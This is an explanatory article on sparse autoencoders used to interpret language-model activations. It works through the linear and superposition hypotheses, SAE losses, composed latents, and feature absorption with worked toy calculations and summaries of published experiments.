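# Feature absorption and composed latents in sparse autoencoders

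## Sparse autoencoders and what their latents are meant to represent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large set. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or words beginning with S, but this fails in some regular ways. In feature absorption, a part that seems to track a general concept does not switch on for certain specific cases. In composition, one part stands for a frequent combination of concepts. Both problems arise from the quantity that training minimises.

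### Directions in activation space

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation vector $x$. One can picture $x$ as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. Researchers often take $x$ from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in this space, and the amount of that direction in $x$ gives the strength of the concept. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

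$$x \approx \sum_i m_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $m_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly every concept on any one token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept that the model represents as a direction in this way is a feature.

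Models seem to need far more features than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they fit these features in by representing them as directions that are nearly perpendicular. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. This would explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

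Neither the linear hypothesis nor the superposition hypothesis has been proven. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which models encode information nonlinearly. They also point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when a model has room for every feature, so these neurons are not proof of superposition. The usual argument for SAEs relies on both hypotheses, and to that extent any interpretation of an SAE's output depends on them too.

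### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer, and each unit in that layer is a latent. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the encoder computes the latents' activations $a$ and the decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

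The vector $a$ has one entry per latent. The number of latents, $h$, is the SAE's width and is normally several times $d$. The terms $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry in $a$ is above zero.

Each latent therefore has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines when the latent fires, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that determines what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The equations do not require these two directions to be the same.

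The classic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Ideally, the penalty would apply to L0, the average number of latents that fire per input. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and L1 is used instead. They also explain that SAEs usually hold every decoder direction at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving all the activations and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions.

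The loss contains no term for whether a latent means anything. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would have no structure worth studying.

### A worked example with two latents

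Suppose $d = 2$ and the model has only two features: "country", with direction $f_1 = (1, 0)$, and "starts with C", with direction $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, is 0.6. It would be 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. (An overlap of 0.6 is large for two unrelated features, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.)

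Suppose the SAE has two latents, no biases, and decoder directions equal to $f_1$ and $f_2$. Encoder directions $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$ work. On "Canada", both features are present at strength 1, so the activation is $x = f_1 + f_2 = (1.6, 0.8)$. The first latent is $1.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1$ and the second is $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the reconstruction is exact. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. On "Peru", only "country" is present, at strength 2, so $x = (2, 0)$ and the latents are 2 and 0. The loss is again 0.2.

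If the encoder copies the decoder directions, the first latent still gets 2 on "Peru", but the second gets $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and fires on a word that does not begin with C. The reconstruction becomes $(2.72, 0.96)$, the squared error is 1.44, the penalty is 0.32, and the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.76. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving a latent's encoder direction away from its decoder direction, which lets the encoder cancel the contributions of other features. With more latents than dimensions, no choice of encoder directions can cancel every overlap, so negative biases or thresholds have to hold the small leftover values at zero.

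L1 also has a side effect in the same example. If the first latent came out at 1.95 on "Peru" instead of the correct 2, the error would be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, slightly lower than the total for the correct value. Gao and colleagues describe this as a bias that shrinks all positive activations toward zero, and it is one reason several alternatives to L1 exist.

### Other ways to obtain sparsity

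A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error with no L1 penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit across a batch instead. The SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. A sparsity term in the loss keeps the number of active latents down.

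As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs set L0 directly, whereas L1 and JumpReLU SAEs control it indirectly through a coefficient. Either way, someone has to choose a target, and all of these designs penalize or prevent using many latents at once.

The number of latents varies widely between SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Much of the later evidence comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

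### Latents, features and how features nest

Early papers, including Bricken and colleagues', used "feature" for both the concept in the model and the SAE unit meant to capture it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "feature" only for the concept and call the unit a "latent". The distinction matters because a latent can appear to match a feature exactly when it does not.

Some features are active only when a more general feature is also active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the more general feature the parent and the other the child. For example, "the word short" is a child of "starts with S", because every occurrence of "short" begins with S, as do many other words. "Country" and "starts with C" are not parent and child, since each often occurs without the other.

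Nesting is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which is a pattern seen across SAEs of different widths. Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, when they trained progressively wider SAEs on the same one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had a single latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters within base64, another mostly on digits, and the last on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover what the single latent had covered. A still wider SAE had over a hundred latents that responded primarily to the word "the", each in its own kind of context.

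This kind of splitting is inconvenient for the analyst but may do no other harm, because someone who finds all three base64 latents can still combine them to recover the general concept.

### Checking a latent against a concept

Researchers need a reference for where a concept is present before they can say that a latent misses it. They usually use a linear probe, a classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on activation vectors labelled for the concept, such as whether the token starts with S. The probe's weights form a direction, which researchers can compare with a latent's encoder or decoder direction by cosine similarity. A successful probe shows that the activations represent the concept linearly, but not that the model uses this information.

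A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that takes only $k$ latents as inputs. Chanin and colleagues choose the $k$ latents by first training a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. They use these probes to measure splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one latent for tokens beginning with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A probe with two latents detected the letter much better than a probe with one.

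"Better" here refers to the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues reported a latent that responds to Arabic script with high precision. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Recall was lower. In a sample of random texts, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent specific to Arabic script fired there instead.

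A latent's firing pattern alone does not show whether the model's output depends on that latent. To test this, researchers ablate the latent by setting its activation to zero, then run the remaining layers and record how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens.

### Naming a latent from its strongest activations

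The latents of a trained SAE have no labels. To name a latent, people collect the texts on which it fires most strongly, look for what they share, and write a short description. When there are thousands or millions of latents, a language model reads the texts instead. A common way to check a description is to have a language model use it to predict where the latent will fire on new text, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

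Bricken and colleagues saw that many neurons with mixed meanings look clean in their top examples and reveal the mixture only at weaker activations, so they sampled texts from the whole range of activation strengths. This corrects the estimate of precision but doesn't help with recall, because the latent fired on every text in the sample. An input that the latent should have fired on but didn't has an activation of zero, so it is never sampled. A reader who saw only the Arabic latent's activating texts would find Arabic script on nearly every line and couldn't learn that the latent misses "al-".

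Automated scores can miss the same gap. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" earned a high score. The explanation included every case where the latent fired but also many where it didn't, and the scoring method gave too little weight to those false positives. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

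Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such gaps are in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model texts on which a latent fired, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share on which the latent fired again, which they call the latent's sensitivity. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

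That is about 6% of the latents that looked best, but the test left out latents that fire rarely and latents that stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the latents' example texts. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents passed this filter, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour simpler ones. The language model could also have misread the pattern and written texts that should not have activated the latent. However, human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate their latents indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating texts. This is decent evidence that most of the misses were real, but it does not explain them, and absorption is only one possible cause. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, even though wider SAEs reconstruct activations better and tend to score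 higher on interpretability.

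## Composed latents: one latent for a combination of features

A composed latent fires when two or more features occur together, and it represents their sum as a single direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes as separate features. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so two latents fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. Both SAEs reconstruct the input, but the nine-latent one is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though colour and shape vary independently and no latent stands for "blue" alone.

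### Till's argument

Till (2024) argued in the blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the same pressure can remove a feature from the SAE altogether. His example is a layer with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is much rarer. The SAE has three latents, exactly enough to give each feature its own.

The SAE can also use its three latents differently. One fires when feature 1 occurs without feature 2, another fires when feature 2 occurs without feature 1, and the third fires when both occur and writes their sum. An input that contains both features then needs only one active latent, where the intended solution needs two. But no latent is left for feature 3, so the SAE can't reconstruct that part of the activation when feature 3 appears. If feature 3 is rare enough and the sparsity penalty strong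 enough, this solution still has a lower loss than the intended one, because the reduction in sparsity penalty on the common pair outweighs the occasional reconstruction error.

An analyst who studies this SAE never learns that feature 3 exists. The composed latent is also hard to spot, because the texts it fires on share something a person can describe. Till saw no obvious way to tell such a latent from one that captures a single feature. His argument assumes that the model's real features are atomic, so that "1 and 2 together" is not a feature in its own right, but researchers dispute that assumption.

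### The trade in numbers

Till gave no figures, so the following calculation is an added illustration. Suppose the three features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. The SAE uses the L1 loss given earlier, and its decoder directions have length 1.

With separate latents, the activation $f_1 + f_2$ needs two latents at 1 each, for an L1 of 2. The composed latent has the decoder direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the sum scaled down from length $\sqrt{2}$ to 1. It must fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reconstruct the sum, so using it lowers the L1 penalty by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$, each time the pair occurs.

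When feature 3 has its own latent, each occurrence adds $\lambda$ to the loss. When it has none, there is no penalty but the squared error is 1, so the loss goes up by $1 - \lambda$. Composing the pair at the expense of feature 3 pays when

$$(2-\sqrt{2})\,\lambda\,p_{12} > (1-\lambda)\,p_3,$$

where $p_{12}$ is the share of inputs that contain both features 1 and 2, and $p_3$ is the share that contain feature 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p_{12} = 0.2$, this means $p_3$ below about 0.013. A feature present on one input in a hundred would lose its latent. (This ignores the L1 shrinkage described earlier. Including it lowers the threshold slightly, to about 0.012.)

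The incentive to compose can remain under other ways of enforcing sparsity, though the numbers change. If the penalty counts active latents, as the sparsity term of a JumpReLU SAE does, the composed latent reduces the penalty by a full $\lambda$ per pair, and the threshold rises to about 0.022. In a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, separate latents can reconstruct only half of the pair, while a composed latent reconstructs all of it. If feature 3 always appears alone, composing is then better whenever the pair is more common than feature 3. With $k = 2$, separate latents already reconstruct the pair exactly, so composing has no advantage. The incentive in TopK SAEs therefore depends on whether $k$ is too small for separate latents to reconstruct the input.

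### An encoder that separates the pair from its parts

The saving requires that only one latent fires on each of these inputs, and that is not automatic. Feature 1 alone overlaps with the composed direction, and the pair overlaps with both of the individual directions. A commenter under Till's post asked what encoder biases could achieve the saving, and another commenter supplied a working set of weights. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of features 1 and 2 in the activation. Rescaled for decoder directions of length 1, the commenter's encoder is

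$$a_{1\text{ only}} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$a_{2\text{ only}} = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$a_{\text{both}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big)$$

| Features present | "1 only" latent | "2 only" latent | "Both" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | $\sqrt{2}$ |

The negative weights switch off each individual latent when the other feature is present, and the bias keeps the composed latent at zero unless both features are present. The SAE reconstructs all three kinds of input exactly.

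However, the scheme depends on the features having fixed strengths. If feature 1 appears alone at strength 2, the "1 only" latent correctly gives 2, but the composed latent also fires, giving $\sqrt{2}(2 - 1) = \sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction becomes $(3, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, with a squared error of 2. Changing the weights can't remove this problem. A latent that stays off for feature 1 alone at every strength can't have a positive weight on feature 1 or a positive bias. The same goes for feature 2, and a latent with no positive weights and no positive bias never fires on the pair either. Till similarly doubted in the comments that an SAE with one hidden layer could stop latents from firing on neighbouring directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude. Composed latents in real SAEs should therefore fire on single features more than the argument suggests, and their savings should be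 smaller.

### Lower penalties and wider SAEs

One response is to lower $\lambda$, so that leaving out a feature increases the loss more than the composed latent reduces it. In the calculation above, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the threshold for $p_3$ from 0.013 to about 0.0012. Till replied that a weaker penalty also gives up the sparsity meant to separate the features, and that there may be no value of $\lambda$ that avoids both problems. He pointed out that Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting throughout their SAEs despite trying several penalties, and he attributed the splitting to composition. This is weak evidence, since splitting has other possible explanations. But the calculation partly supports him, because the threshold shrinks with $\lambda$ and stays above zero for any positive $\lambda$. Some features in language are extremely rare, so a lower penalty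 protects more features but not all of them.

Another response is to add latents. A fourth latent lets the SAE represent feature 3, the rare one, but doesn't remove the composed latent, because a spare latent devoted to the pair lowers the loss by $0.59\lambda$ each time the pair occurs and never raises it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that composition gets worse as SAEs grow, because a wider SAE has more room for combinations.

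A wider SAE might still not learn a latent for the rare feature, feature 3. The example so far assumes that features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportions, so one composed latent covers every occurrence of the pair. Till next let the proportions vary. If feature 1 is sometimes twice as strong as feature 2, the activation is $2f_1 + f_2$, which points in a different direction from $f_1 + f_2$. Separate latents have an L1 of 3 on this input, while a latent pointing exactly along it has an L1 of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Features can occur together in any number of ratios, and adding a latent for another common ratio may reduce the loss more than adding one for feature 3. Till expected a real model to have a huge number of such mixtures, because many groups of features often occur together at varying strengths. Even if an SAE were wide enough to hold all the mixtures and all the rare features,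 the analyst would have to search for individual features among large numbers of slightly different mixtures.

Additional composed latents bring diminishing returns, though. Once a latent for $f_1 + f_2$ exists, the activation $2f_1 + f_2$ is equal to that latent at $\sqrt{2}$ plus a latent for feature 1 at 1. If the encoder can produce those values, the L1 is 2.41, and a dedicated latent for the 2:1 ratio saves only another 0.18, less than a third of what the first composed latent saved. A wide enough SAE should therefore reach a point where a latent for feature 3 is more useful than a latent for another ratio. An encoder that can't produce the ideal values would delay that point, so it is hard to say how wide the SAE must be.

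There are some signs of composition in language models. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared the decoder directions of smaller and larger ones. Some latents in the larger SAEs fitted the usual pattern of feature splitting, but others were close to several latents in a smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would be close to both "blue" and "square". Separately, a commenter under Till's post measured the decoder directions of another GPT-2 Small SAE and found them much less perpendicular than random directions would be. Composed latents would produce this pattern because latents that share a component point in similar directions, but so would a model whose own features overlap. Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check against, so researchers turned to synthetic data, where they choose the features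 themselves.

### Two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (March 2024), Anders, Neo and colleagues tested Till's prediction in about the smallest setting that allows it. Their data had four features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained exactly one colour and one shape, all four pairs were equally likely, and each feature's strength was a random number between 0 and 1. They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions and recover them. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations. An SAE's decoder directions lie along the axes if it recovers the original features and along the diagonals if it learns composed pairs.

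They varied the learning rate and the L1 coefficient over two orders of magnitude and trained five SAEs at each setting. In one version of the data, the colour and the shape in an input always had equal strength. At a middling setting, four of the five SAEs recovered no original features and the other recovered one. Only one setting produced an SAE that mostly matched the original features. When the two strengths were independent, nearly all the SAEs matched the original features almost perfectly. With equal strengths, a few runs with a high learning rate and a low L1 coefficient did find the original features, but other runs at the same settings found composed pairs and reached a lower loss.

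Since every input in these data was a pair, Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More of the SAEs found the original features, but not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect.

Shehper, a commenter on the post, objected that the activations don't show which axes the experimenters intended, because the same points could have come from features along the diagonals. On this view, an SAE succeeds if it finds four directions that are sufficient to describe the data. Another commenter added that the diagonals are the natural description of the equal-strength data, since every point lies on one, and that using them also allows smaller activations. Anders accepted that the features in this version weren't the ones he had meant to include. He still thought a rotated answer would be a problem in a language model,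 because an analyst with latents for "the" in context A, in context B and in context C would have no clear way to recover "the". But he agreed that no feature had gone missing, unlike in Till's example, where feature 3 is missing.

A short calculation, again not from the post, supports the objection and shows how much of the result comes from L1. If the axes are perpendicular and an input has strengths $a$ and $b$, latents along the axes have an L1 of $a + b$, and latents along the diagonals have an L1 of $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$. When the strengths are equal, the diagonals reduce the penalty by 29%. When the strengths are independent, the average L1 is 1 for the axes and about 0.94 for the diagonals, a difference of only 6%. In that case both solutions need two active latents on almost every input, so their L0 is the same, and a penalty on the number of active latents would give no reason to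 prefer the diagonals. L1 favors the diagonals because it also measures the size of the activations.

The comparison reverses for an input with a single feature, because one latent along an axis can represent it but two diagonal latents have to combine. When 75% of inputs have a single feature and strengths are independent, the axes average about 0.63 and the diagonals about 0.77. The original features therefore gave a lower loss in that experiment, and SAEs that still learned composed pairs had probably got stuck before reaching the lowest loss. Till had noticed something similar in the equal-strength results, where aligning exactly with the diagonals was the best solution but few settings came close, and he suggested that SAEs this small may get trapped in poor solutions. The experiment shows that SAEs can learn combinations instead of individual features when the data consist of combinations,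 but it is much weaker evidence that they do so when the individual features often appear alone.

### When composition does not pay

Two sets of two features is an unusual case because it has four features and four pairs. Anders and colleagues pointed out that two sets of $N$ features contain $2N$ features but form $N^2$ pairs. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE needs 20 latents to cover the features but 100 to cover the pairs, and each pair appears on only 1% of inputs. They expected SAEs to recover the individual features once $N$ was large. The number of combinations grows quickly with more sets, and five sets of ten features have 100,000 combinations but only 50 features. An SAE trained on a language model also has to divide its latents among everything the model represents, so latents used for combinations in one area are unavailable for features in others.

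For a composed latent to lower the loss by replacing another feature's latent, feature frequencies must also be uneven. Suppose all features are independent and each is present with the same probability $p$, so that any pair occurs with probability $p^2$. The earlier inequality then becomes $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda p^2 > (1-\lambda)p$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this would require $p$ to be above 15, which is impossible for a probability. The replacement Till describes lowers the loss only if the pair is far more common than the feature that loses its latent. This does not apply to an SAE with spare latents, where a composed latent can be added without replacing another.

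Whether combinations are sparser also depends on how many features are active at once. A reply in the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from Apollo Research, gave a counterexample to the idea that SAEs always learn combinations. It used two independent groups of nine features, with an average of three active in each group. If the SAE has a latent for each of the 81 combinations, nine latents fire, because each of the three active features in one group pairs with each of the three in the other. If it has a latent for each of the 18 features, only six fire, so it needs fewer latents in total and uses fewer at a time. With $m$ active features in each group, there are $m^2$ active combinations and $2m$ active features. Combinations are therefore sparser when $m = 1$, as in the colour-and-shape case, equally sparse when $m = 2$, and less sparse when $m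 > 2$.

This count uses L0, and the result can differ under L1. With exactly three features active in each group at strength 1, the nine combination latents can reconstruct the activation exactly by each firing at $\sqrt{2}/3$, for a total L1 of about 4.2, against 6 for separate latents. But this works only when both groups have the same number of active features. If three are active in one group and two in the other, latents that write equal amounts of both groups can't produce the right total for each. So the counterexample is sound for SAEs that limit L0, but for L1 it depends on how much the number of active features varies. The sparser description also need not be the one the model uses, as the reply made clear.

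Experiments with independent features have mostly found little sign of composed latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 70 known features. They compared the latents that fired when two features were present with those that fired for each feature alone. If an SAE had learned a composed latent for the pair, the individual latents would have switched off and the two sets would differ. In sufficiently wide SAEs the sets matched closely, so extra width did not lead to composition. In a language model, however, some latents that fired on a noun alone stopped firing when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Composed latents could cause this, but the model may also represent the noun differently after an adjective, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

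Training may also fail to reach a composed solution that has a lower loss. Plascencia (2026) ran the largest of these synthetic tests in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placing 256 features in 64 dimensions and making some of them parent-and-child pairs. For a single nested pair, the best possible set of directions provably has one latent on the parent and another on the sum of parent and child. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under a protocol fixed in advance and another 3,300 with a faster training method. None had a latent that met the criterion for merging two features, which was to lie very close to a weighted sum of them.

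But none of these SAEs recovered all the original features either. Even at the best setting, only 4.6% of the features on average had a distinct latent that closely matched them. The SAEs also weren't very sparse. Across the settings of the 200-SAE experiment, 23% to 48% of latents were active on an average input, compared with only about 2% to 3% of the features. Till's argument concerns SAEs in which the penalty keeps the number of active latents low, so the lack of merging here is weak evidence about them. But the lack of merging does show that a proof about the lowest possible loss is not enough to predict what a trained SAE will contain.

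## Feature absorption: a general latent that does not fire on specific cases

Till's scheme for a common pair of features used three latents, one for each feature alone and one for both together. If one feature never occurs without the other, the latent for that feature alone is unnecessary. Two latents are then enough, so combining the features takes no latent away from anything else. This is the case for parent and child features, since the child never occurs without the parent. Chanin and colleagues call what SAEs learn from such pairs feature absorption.

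Their main example is "starts with S" and the word "short". Suppose an SAE has a latent for each. Ideally both would fire on "short", and each would write only its own direction. Under absorption the two latents behave differently:

| Latent | Fires when the token | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | starts with S and is not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbing latent | is "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

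Feature absorption means that the child's latent also adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction, and the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present. The reconstruction is as good as in the ideal case, but "short" needs one active latent instead of two.

The main latent's only mistakes are failures to fire, so, as with the Arabic-script latent, an analyst can't find them by reading the texts on which it fires. The S-words it misses look arbitrary because they depend on which S-words happen to have latents of their own. An analyst can recombine the latents that ordinary feature splitting produces, but an absorbing latent looks like a latent for a single word, so recovering all of "starts with S" would require finding every word that has an absorbing latent.

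### A toy model with one nested pair

To test whether nesting causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with four features. The features are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. Each SAE has four latents, enough for one per feature, and the stated L1 coefficient is only 0.00003. Training used 100 million activations.

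When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them. In a second run, feature 1 occurs only when feature 0 does. Feature 1 still occurs in 5% of all inputs, which is one in five of the inputs that contain feature 0. The latent for feature 0 keeps the correct decoder direction but stops firing when feature 1 is present, and the latent for feature 1 outputs the sum of the two features' directions. Features 2 and 3 are still independent, and their latents remain correct.

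In sample activations from a companion post, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, the main latent fires at 0.99 on an input with feature 0 alone. On an input with features 0 and 1, the main latent is at zero and the absorbing latent fires at 1.42. The post also repeats the experiment with a larger L1 coefficient of 0.03 and ten features in nine dimensions, where every feature overlaps slightly with the others. Absorption appeared again in this run.

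Only the pattern of co-occurrence changed between the two four-feature runs, so that change must have caused the absorption. The SAE had enough latents for every feature, so absorption doesn't require a shortage of latents. But the nesting was perfect and the strengths never varied, which is unlikely to be true in a language model.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the loss in this kind of setting. Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, perpendicular and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. The encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of the two latents are

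$$e_p = f_p - \delta f_c, \qquad e_c = f_c$$

$$d_p = f_p, \qquad d_c = f_c + \delta f_p .$$

With $\delta = 0$ these are the ideal latents, and with $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. There are no biases.

If the input contains only the parent, $x = f_p$, the main latent fires at 1 and the other stays at zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If it contains both features, $x = f_p + f_c$, the main latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the absorbing latent at 1. The reconstruction is

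$$(1-\delta) f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. An input with neither feature gives zero, as it should. The SAE would make an error only on the child alone, where it would add $\delta f_p$ although the parent is absent, and nesting rules that input out.

The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ in the first case and 1 in the second, so their average sum is

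$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls at the rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ increases. Since the reconstruction error stays at zero, the total loss is lowest at full absorption.

In the toy model, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, so the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The main latent should fire on 25% of inputs but now fires on 20%, so its recall drops from 100% to 80% while its precision stays at 100%. The loss of recall equals the share of the parent's occurrences that involve an absorbed child, so a parent with many common children could lose most of its recall.

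### Decoder length and the number of active latents

In the proof, the absorbing latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ increases. SAEs usually hold these lengths at 1, and part of the saving in the proof comes from letting one of them grow, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the length fixed. (The paper does not do this.) With a decoder direction of length 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the L1 of an input with both features becomes

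$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This still falls throughout the range, from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In the toy model, the average falls from 0.30 to about 0.27 instead of 0.25. The reduction is a little over half of what the proof gives, but the conclusion still holds. The value of 1.42 in the sample activations also fits this version, since the original predicts 1.

By contrast, the number of active latents changes only when absorption is complete. By another calculation that is not in the paper, an input with both features has two active latents for every $\delta$ below 1, and one at $\delta = 1$. The toy model's L0 would therefore stay at its true value of 0.40 for $\delta$ below 1 and drop to 0.35 at $\delta = 1$. Partial absorption would not reduce a penalty on this number, so the proof does not show how training with such a penalty would reach complete absorption.

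An earlier version of the proof, in the post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, covers the $L_p$ norms, a wider family of penalties that includes L1 ($p = 1$). Its formula for an input with both features, $(2-\delta)^{1/p}$, is exact only when $p = 1$, $\delta = 0$ or $\delta = 1$. The correct norm of the two activations is $\big((1-\delta)^p + 1\big)^{1/p}$, but this also falls as $\delta$ increases, so the conclusion holds under the post's assumptions. The post also predicts absorption in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs because they too reward sparsity. That is a reasonable guess, but the derivation doesn't cover them.

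### Beyond one family of weights

The proof compares only SAEs whose weights have the form above. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, obtained a more general result by replacing the encoder's output with the best possible non-negative activations for each input. Assuming an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, Dorrell derived conditions that any solution must meet if no small change can improve it.

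One necessary condition for an SAE to be at an optimum concerns the values that a latent takes while another latent is off. If the "labrador" latent is always zero while the "dog" latent is off, the condition holds only if their decoder directions are identical. So an SAE with separate, correctly nested latents for "dog" and "labrador" is never at an optimum, whatever the angle between their decoder directions. Absorption turns the pair into "dogs other than labradors" and "labradors". These latents never fire together, so they can satisfy the condition. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as feature splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

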